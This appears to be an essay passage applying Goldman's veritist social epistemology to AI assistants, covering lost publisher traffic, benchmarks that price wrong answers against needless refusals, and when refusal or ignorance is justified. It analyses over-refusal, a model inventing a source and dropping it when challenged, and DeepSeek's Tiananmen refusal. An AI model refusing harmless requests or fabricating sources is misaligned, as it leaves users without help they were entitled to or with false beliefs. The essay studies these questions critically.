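If assistants reduce visits to publishers' sites, the companies that make the assistants could pay publishers for their content. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI could pay the newspaper's owner, News Corp, more than $250 million over five years. For comparison, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site funded by advertising would lose between $11 million and $37 million a year if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did.

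Most publishers are in a weaker position than News Corp. Until 2026, a website had to give up some of its search traffic to keep its content out of Google's AI summaries. After a British competition order, Google let every site opt out without losing search traffic from 31 August. Liu followed about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies, and compared them with 180,000 that didn't. A week after the change, summaries still cited more than 99.5 percent of the blocking sites for which Liu had full records, and Liu found no sign of withdrawals by mid-November.

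The owners of these sites may be content with the summaries, or they may have realized that leaving alone would achieve little, because Google would cite a competitor and still show the summary above the search results. A publisher gets paid only if it can credibly threaten to withhold something Google needs, so publishers that are hard to replace, or that bargain as a group, should do better. Liu cites trade press reports that Google pays about a hundred publishers. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could concentrate money among large publishers and make them dependent on Google.

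Withholding content also hurts users. Liu cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. If AI companies respect these blocks and don't pay for access, their models will learn from a worse selection of news. Payment helps Wikipedia and Stack Overflow less than it helps news sites, because their contributors are volunteers. Some of them write because other people read their work, and paying the site's owner doesn't bring those readers back.

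### Knowledge that AI produces

Besides drawing on existing sources, AI systems discover things that no source contained. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories had worked out by experiment. AI systems also produce new mathematical proofs, and software can check many of them, so nobody has to take those on trust. A coding assistant can run a program to see whether its answer works, so it may need Stack Overflow less than earlier models did.

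In some fields, such discoveries could more than replace what is lost. They are less likely to do so where someone has to be present to learn the truth. An AI system can transcribe a recorded council meeting, but it can't easily persuade a frightened official to explain what happened beforehand. Even AlphaFold relied on scientists sharing their results, since it learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures in a public database. The answers a coding assistant finds for itself also stay private unless someone publishes them.

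### A judgment over ten years

An audit of today's answers can't show whether an assistant is using up its sources or helping to maintain them. The table gives an invented example in which people ask 100 questions a year and believe every answer. Without an assistant, they would be right 80 percent of the time every year. With one, they are right 88 percent of the time in the first year, and that figure then changes at a constant rate.

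| Yearly change in accuracy | Accuracy in year ten | Extra true beliefs per person in year one | Extra true beliefs per person over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 2 points | 70% | 8 | −10 |
| Down 1 point | 79% | 8 | 35 |
| Up 0.5 points | 92.5% | 8 | 102.5 |

All three assistants look equally good in the first year. A decline of one point a year still leaves people better off over the decade as a whole, although by the end they are slightly worse off than they would be without assistants. At two points a year, the later losses outweigh the early gains. Nobody has measured this rate, and the studies of clicks and page views can't supply it because they measure only the loss of readers.

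The sources that assistants are compared with also change over time. In the first row, other websites might have declined to 60 percent by year ten because they had lost readers and income. Anyone choosing a source that year would be right to prefer the assistant, at 70 percent, and a study comparing the two would show it ahead by ten points. Without assistants, people would still have had sources at 80 percent. Because none would remain at that level, comparing existing sources would not reveal the loss. To detect it, researchers would need to track the supply of information itself, for example by counting the reporters who cover courts and councils, the editors who check Wikipedia's entries, and the difficult questions that people still answer in public.

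## Weighing the standards against one another, and against other values

Even with such counts, someone comparing two sources would have to decide how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose people put the same 1,000 questions to each of two sources and believe every answer. Source A answers 950 and is right 90 percent of the time, so people end up with 855 true beliefs and 95 false ones. B answers only 600 but is right 97 percent of the time, which gives 582 true beliefs and 18 false ones. A has more power but is less reliable than B.

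To compare them, give each true belief 1 point, ignorance 0 and each false belief minus k points:

score of A = 855 − 95k

score of B = 582 − 18k

The scores are equal when 77k = 273, so A is better until k reaches about 3.5.

| Cost of a false belief (k) | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 855 | 582 | A |
| 1 | 760 | 564 | A |
| 3 | 570 | 528 | A |
| 4 | 475 | 510 | B |
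| 10 | −95 | 402 | B |
| 40 | −2,945 | −138 | Neither |

Goldman's all-or-nothing scale amounts to k = 1, the value Jackson and colleagues chose for their benchmark. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, sets k at 4, so a system should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. The two scoring rules would therefore rank A and B in opposite orders for the same answers.

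Someone who idly wonders what killed the dinosaurs loses little by being wrong. If k is 1 for her, A is ahead by almost 200 points. For someone deciding whether two medicines are safe to take together, k might be 10, which would make A worse than no source at all. The harm can also depend on the kind of error. Being told wrongly that the combination is unsafe may lead to a call to a pharmacist, while being told wrongly that it is safe may put the patient in hospital.

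High stakes don't always favour the cautious source, though. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs an answer right away. If we deduct 1 point for each unanswered question, A loses another 50 points and B another 400, so A stays ahead until k reaches about 8.

### Pricing errors one at a time

A single value of k for all questions is crude. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a separate penalty for each of 15,000 questions. They showed AI models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answers would do the most and least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on them. A statistical model combined these choices into one scale, on which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses between 0.07 and 105 points, with an average of 5.1.

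Lei and colleagues also charge 2 points for a needless refusal, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If a wrong answer costs L and a needless refusal costs C, a model with probability p of being right should answer when p − (1 − p)L is at least −C, which works out to

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

For the median question, L is 2, so the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. The threshold is 51 percent for a question with the average L and 97 percent for the question with the highest. If needless refusals carried no penalty, these three thresholds would be 67, 84 and 99 percent.

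OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75 percent of the answerable questions right, compared with 62 percent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.82 to 0.73, where 1 is the best possible. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in fields where errors counted for little and lost more where they counted heavily. The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of caution, because half of its questions have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise, and real users presumably ask fewer such questions. Gemini refused 92 percent of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62 percent.

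The penalties for wrong answers also depend on judgment. When 25 graduate students ranked 1,500 of the questions by the harm of a wrong answer, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the AI models' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Such comparisons show only how harmful one error is relative to another, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the median penalty themselves. They set it at 2, based on research into how heavily people weigh losses against gains. They also chose the penalty for a refusal. Small changes to it hardly affected how the models ranked, but raising it from 2 to 16 reordered them substantially.

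Models don't yet seem able to make these judgments for themselves. Telling models to consider the risk before answering raised one model's score by 0.14 and another's by less than 0.01.

### Why no fixed ranking of the standards works

Ranking the standards by importance, and using the lower ones only to break ties, would be simpler but would give implausible results. If reliability came first, a source that answered only one question in a thousand, but got it right, would beat both A and B. If power came first, a source with 856 right answers and 144 wrong ones would beat A, even though it gives only one more right answer than A and 49 more wrong ones.

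Fecundity can't have a fixed place among the standards either. At k = 4, B does each user slightly more good than A, but A would do more good in total if it had a tenth more users than B. At k = 10, every extra user lowers A's total.

The philosopher Isaac Levi took a similar view of individual inquirers in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that an inquirer wants both truth and "relief from agnosticism", meaning an informative answer. These aims conflict, because "X will win or X will not win" is certain to be true but gives no information. Levi defined a family of ways to balance the two aims and held that all were permissible. Assistants face the same choice within a single answer. "Registration closes in October" is more likely to be right than "registration closes on 5 October", but less useful to someone making plans.

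A source that gives people fewer true beliefs than A and more false ones is worse than A at any value of k. The weights matter only when each source is better than the other in some respect, as with A and B.

### Trivial truths

Most truths are worthless to us, which is odd if truth is what matters. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorizing the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich her mind. He also imagines a person at a library desk who could count the 53 motes of dust on it. Some philosophers reply that even these truths have a little value, which more pressing concerns outweigh. Grimm finds this hard to believe, since he thinks counting dust would not be worth doing even for someone with unlimited time.

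The objection has little force against Goldman's measure, which counts only questions that interest the person. But some questions interest a person more than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are idle and 100 are about health. Assistant C gets 95 percent of the idle questions right and 70 percent of the health questions, while assistant D gets 90 percent of each. C answers more questions correctly, 925 to 900, but D scores higher if a health question counts more than 2.25 times as much as an idle one.

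Some critics say that a theory with such weights is no longer about knowledge, because it depends on what people happen to care about. In *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology*, Fallis answers that a theory meant to guide people's decisions must consider their other interests. This seems right, but then somebody must choose the weights. Users' curiosity is an imperfect guide, because a person may care more about football than about how her medicines interact until an interaction affects her. A company may prefer weights that flatter its product, and a regulator may neglect questions that matter only to a minority.

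Auditors can avoid part of the problem by publishing separate results for each kind of question. Readers who care mostly about health could then see that D is better for them. This doesn't help a company training one model for everyone, because any training method gives some questions priority over others.

### Grading answers that people dispute

On disputed questions, graders don't agree on the right answers. This doesn't matter for practices that work equally well whichever answer is true. For the others, Olsson suggests estimating the value under each possible answer and weighting by probability:

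value = P(yes) × value if "yes" is true + P(no) × value if "no" is true

This works for medical tests because researchers know roughly how common many diseases are. It works less well for political controversies. Suppose an assistant leans towards "yes" and is right 95 percent of the time when the answer is "yes" but 60 percent when it is "no". A grader who is 90 percent sure of "yes" expects it to be right 91.5 percent of the time, while a grader who is 90 percent sure of "no" expects 63.5 percent. The assistant's score therefore depends partly on whether it shares the grader's opinion.

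People may even disagree about what counts as evidence. Goldman discusses Galileo, who relied on his telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who thought that scripture settled whether the earth goes round the sun. If Bellarmine had graded an assistant's answer to that question, he would have marked the right answer wrong. The philosopher Richard Rorty concluded that neither man's standards were objectively better. One argument for this view is that each could defend his standards only by relying on them, which is circular. Goldman replies that calling circular arguments illegitimate appeals to an objective fact about good reasoning, and relativists deny that such facts exist. If he is right, that argument for relativism fails, but his reply doesn't help anyone find out which grader has the better standards.

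Graders can test an assistant on settled questions similar to the disputed ones. But settled questions may be easier, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence of accuracy on disputed ones. Graders can also wait for some disputes to resolve, such as those over election forecasts. While a dispute is live, they can check whether the assistant accurately reports the evidence and how far experts agree, since both are matters of fact. If a dispute is about values and has no true answer, a veritist can't grade the assistant's answer to it.

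### Whether true belief is enough

Goldman often uses "knowledge" in a weak sense, to mean only true belief. Most philosophers require more, because a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that people can't gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, even though it is generally reliable.

His argument depends on a distinction between reliability and safety. Something is reliable if it succeeds with high probability, and safe if it could not easily fail. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. This parachute is reliable but unsafe, and beliefs can be too. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it has lost, because she would be wrong if a few balls had fallen differently.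 She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper.

Pritchard thinks AI answers resemble the belief based on odds. A model may invent a source and then withdraw it as soon as the user objects. He takes this as evidence that the model is indifferent to the truth, so its true answers could easily have been false.

Pritchard takes the fact that skydivers carry a reserve parachute to show that they want safety as well as reliability. The example is weaker support than it looks, because a skydiver who cared only about probability would carry one too. If each parachute fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a reserve cuts the chance of a fatal failure to one in 10,000.

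He also asks how you would feel if someone tore up your lottery ticket because the odds were against it. You would be appalled, but what you stand to lose can explain this without any appeal to safety. Tearing up a winning ticket would lose you a fortune and checking the result is free, so even a tiny chance of error is too much.

An assistant's answers are also probably not all equally unsafe. It may name the capital of France correctly however a user words the question, but give a different date for a local deadline each time. Auditors could partly measure this difference by asking each question in many ways. Pritchard could reply that the user believes both answers on the same basis, which is that the assistant said so. Whether that reply works depends on how narrowly we describe the process that produced the belief. Critics raise the same difficulty against reliabilism.

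Veritists have a harder time explaining why knowledge seems better than a true belief reached by luck. If truth is all that matters, a belief that is already true gains nothing from having come from a good source. Philosophers call this the swamping problem. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and epistemic value*, regards it as a challenge to veritism in general, but thinks Goldman has a straightforward response available. One of Goldman's own replies is that a true belief from a reliable process has greater future value. If one person gets the right deadline from a good assistant and another gets it from a coin toss, the first is more likely to be right about the next deadline.

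Pritchard allows that people can use AI to gain knowledge, as long as they check its answers and have independent support for them. He and a veritist would therefore give similar advice about a high-stakes decision. They disagree about the many right answers that nobody checks, which a veritist counts as gains.

### Right answers without understanding

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, calls a true belief reflective knowledge when the person who holds it can also give good reasons for it. In his view, language models reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but can't justify it themselves. He worries that the more reliable they become, the less reason people have to learn why the answers are right. People who stop learning a subject also become worse at catching the errors that remain.

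Hila argues his case without measurements, and he grants that language models could also increase understanding. A veritist can accept much of his argument by counting more questions over a longer time. Suppose a student with an assistant gets 95 of 100 problems right, while a student working alone gets 80. On 100 new problems without help, the first student gets 40 right and the second again gets 80. Over both sets, the student who worked alone is ahead by 160 to 135.

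A person can memorize every step of a proof, and so have many true beliefs about it, without understanding why it works. If understanding has value of its own, as some philosophers hold, a veritistic score leaves that value out.

But nobody can understand everything, and Hila himself says that complex societies need reliable ways to pass on information. He thinks the duty to understand applies mainly within a person's own field of competence. On this view, a patient may rely on a source she has reason to trust for the right dose, while a pharmacist ought to know why that dose is right. An assistant that states only the dose gives the patient enough but leaves out the explanation the pharmacist needs.

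### Whether veritism serves the powerful

Steve Fuller, a sociologist who founded a rival school of social epistemology, reviewed Goldman's book in 2000. He objected that Goldman cared about how efficiently a society produces truths and ignored who takes part. He argued that such a standard could favour a small elite of inquirers who manage everyone else's beliefs. According to Fuller, Goldman's "epistemic paternalism" would even justify censorship and deception when the truth might cause unrest.

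Fuller (2007), in *Truth, reliability and the ends of knowledge*, adds that veritists apply their standard selectively. They may hold that some truths aren't worth spreading because the public would draw the wrong conclusions from them. He thinks this makes knowledge a tool for keeping the social order stable.

Deception is odd to defend on veritistic grounds, because it lowers the score of everyone it deceives. A censor would have to show that the public ends up with more true beliefs overall, or admit to pursuing some other goal. A veritistic audit can also embarrass powerful people, for example by showing which questions a government has stopped an assistant from answering. Fuller's charge itself depends on truth, since it is a claim about who gains from what. Goldman similarly argues that sociologists who reject truth have reason to observe laboratories carefully only if they are trying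 to describe them accurately.

Fuller's argument about participation is stronger. Two assistants could produce the same true beliefs, and so get the same veritistic score, even if users helped write the rules for one and a company kept the rules for the other secret. Many people would think the first arrangement fairer. Choosing the weights is also a form of power, and a veritist has no special authority to choose them.

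In the same review, Fuller predicted that reliable ways of producing knowledge would become computer algorithms, subject to patents and traded on the stock market. AI assistants are similar enough to this that his question about participation is more pressing now than in 2000, though companies could sell access to their models without first proving them reliable.

### When ignorance is better

Goldman himself later tied social epistemology less closely to true belief. In his 2009 article, he argues that society is sometimes better off when certain people don't know certain things. Strangers shouldn't know a person's medical records or bank card PIN, and a country fighting a just war needn't tell the enemy its military secrets.

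His less familiar example is about money in politics. In the United States, parties once watched voters cast their ballots, so they could check that they got the votes they had bought. The secret ballot, which arrived in the late nineteenth century, made a promise to sell one's vote worthless. Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed a similar fix for campaign donations, passing them through a blind trust so that candidates couldn't tell who had really given. Goldman finds this more promising than the usual remedy of publishing donors' names. An assistant that could accurately work out the donors from other records would give candidates more true beliefs but defeat the scheme's purpose.

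Goldman expects other philosophers to object that spreading truth is always good from the point of view of knowledge, even when it is bad overall. They could still accept ignorance where it leads to more truth later. For instance, a reporter who hides a source's name may get a story the public would otherwise never read. Goldman answers that truth is often a means to something else, since we want juries to be accurate so that they deliver justice. He therefore compares social epistemology to engineering. Most people want strong bridges, but a small country with aggressive neighbours might want border bridges that carry trucks and collapse under tanks. Engineers can build either kind, but it isn't their job to decide which the country needs.

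An assistant that refuses to reveal a private person's home address protects that person by keeping the user from learning something true, since a more accurate answer would do more harm. Abstaining under uncertainty instead protects the user from a false belief.

Refusals for safety are harder to judge, because the same answer helps some people and lets others do harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous, of whom 995 are parents, carers and nurses and five intend to hurt someone. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if preventing one misuse is worth more than 199 true answers. If four of the five would find the answer elsewhere but the other 995 people would not, preventing one misuse has to be worth more than 995 true answers. For instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, the harm may be so great that refusal is right even if only one asker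 in a million would misuse them.

How the assistant refuses also matters. If it declines openly, the user knows an answer may exist and can look elsewhere. Pretending not to know, or giving a false answer, leaves her with a false belief and a reason to distrust the assistant's other answers. A made-up address could also send a stalker to a stranger's door. Goldman's revision allows that misinformation is occasionally better than knowledge, but for an assistant that many people consult, an open refusal will usually give the same protection with less harm.

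The danger of the revision is that anyone with something to hide can appeal to it. DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings also kept people ignorant for a supposed public good. But it hid a government's conduct from the public, whereas privacy protects individuals who have little power over anyone else. In a British libel case that Goldman discusses, one judge wrote that the press has no duty to help a government hide information of public interest. These examples suggest asking whom the ignorance protects, but social epistemology can't settle whether that protection is justified.

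Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that improving safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. Goldman's original view, that other values can outweigh true belief, may be more useful here than his revised one. If a company counts every safety refusal as a success, its score doesn't show what users lost through those refusals. Auditors could record refusals that protect privacy or safety separately from those made because the assistant was unsure of the answer, and report how many harmless requests it refused along with the dangerous ones.
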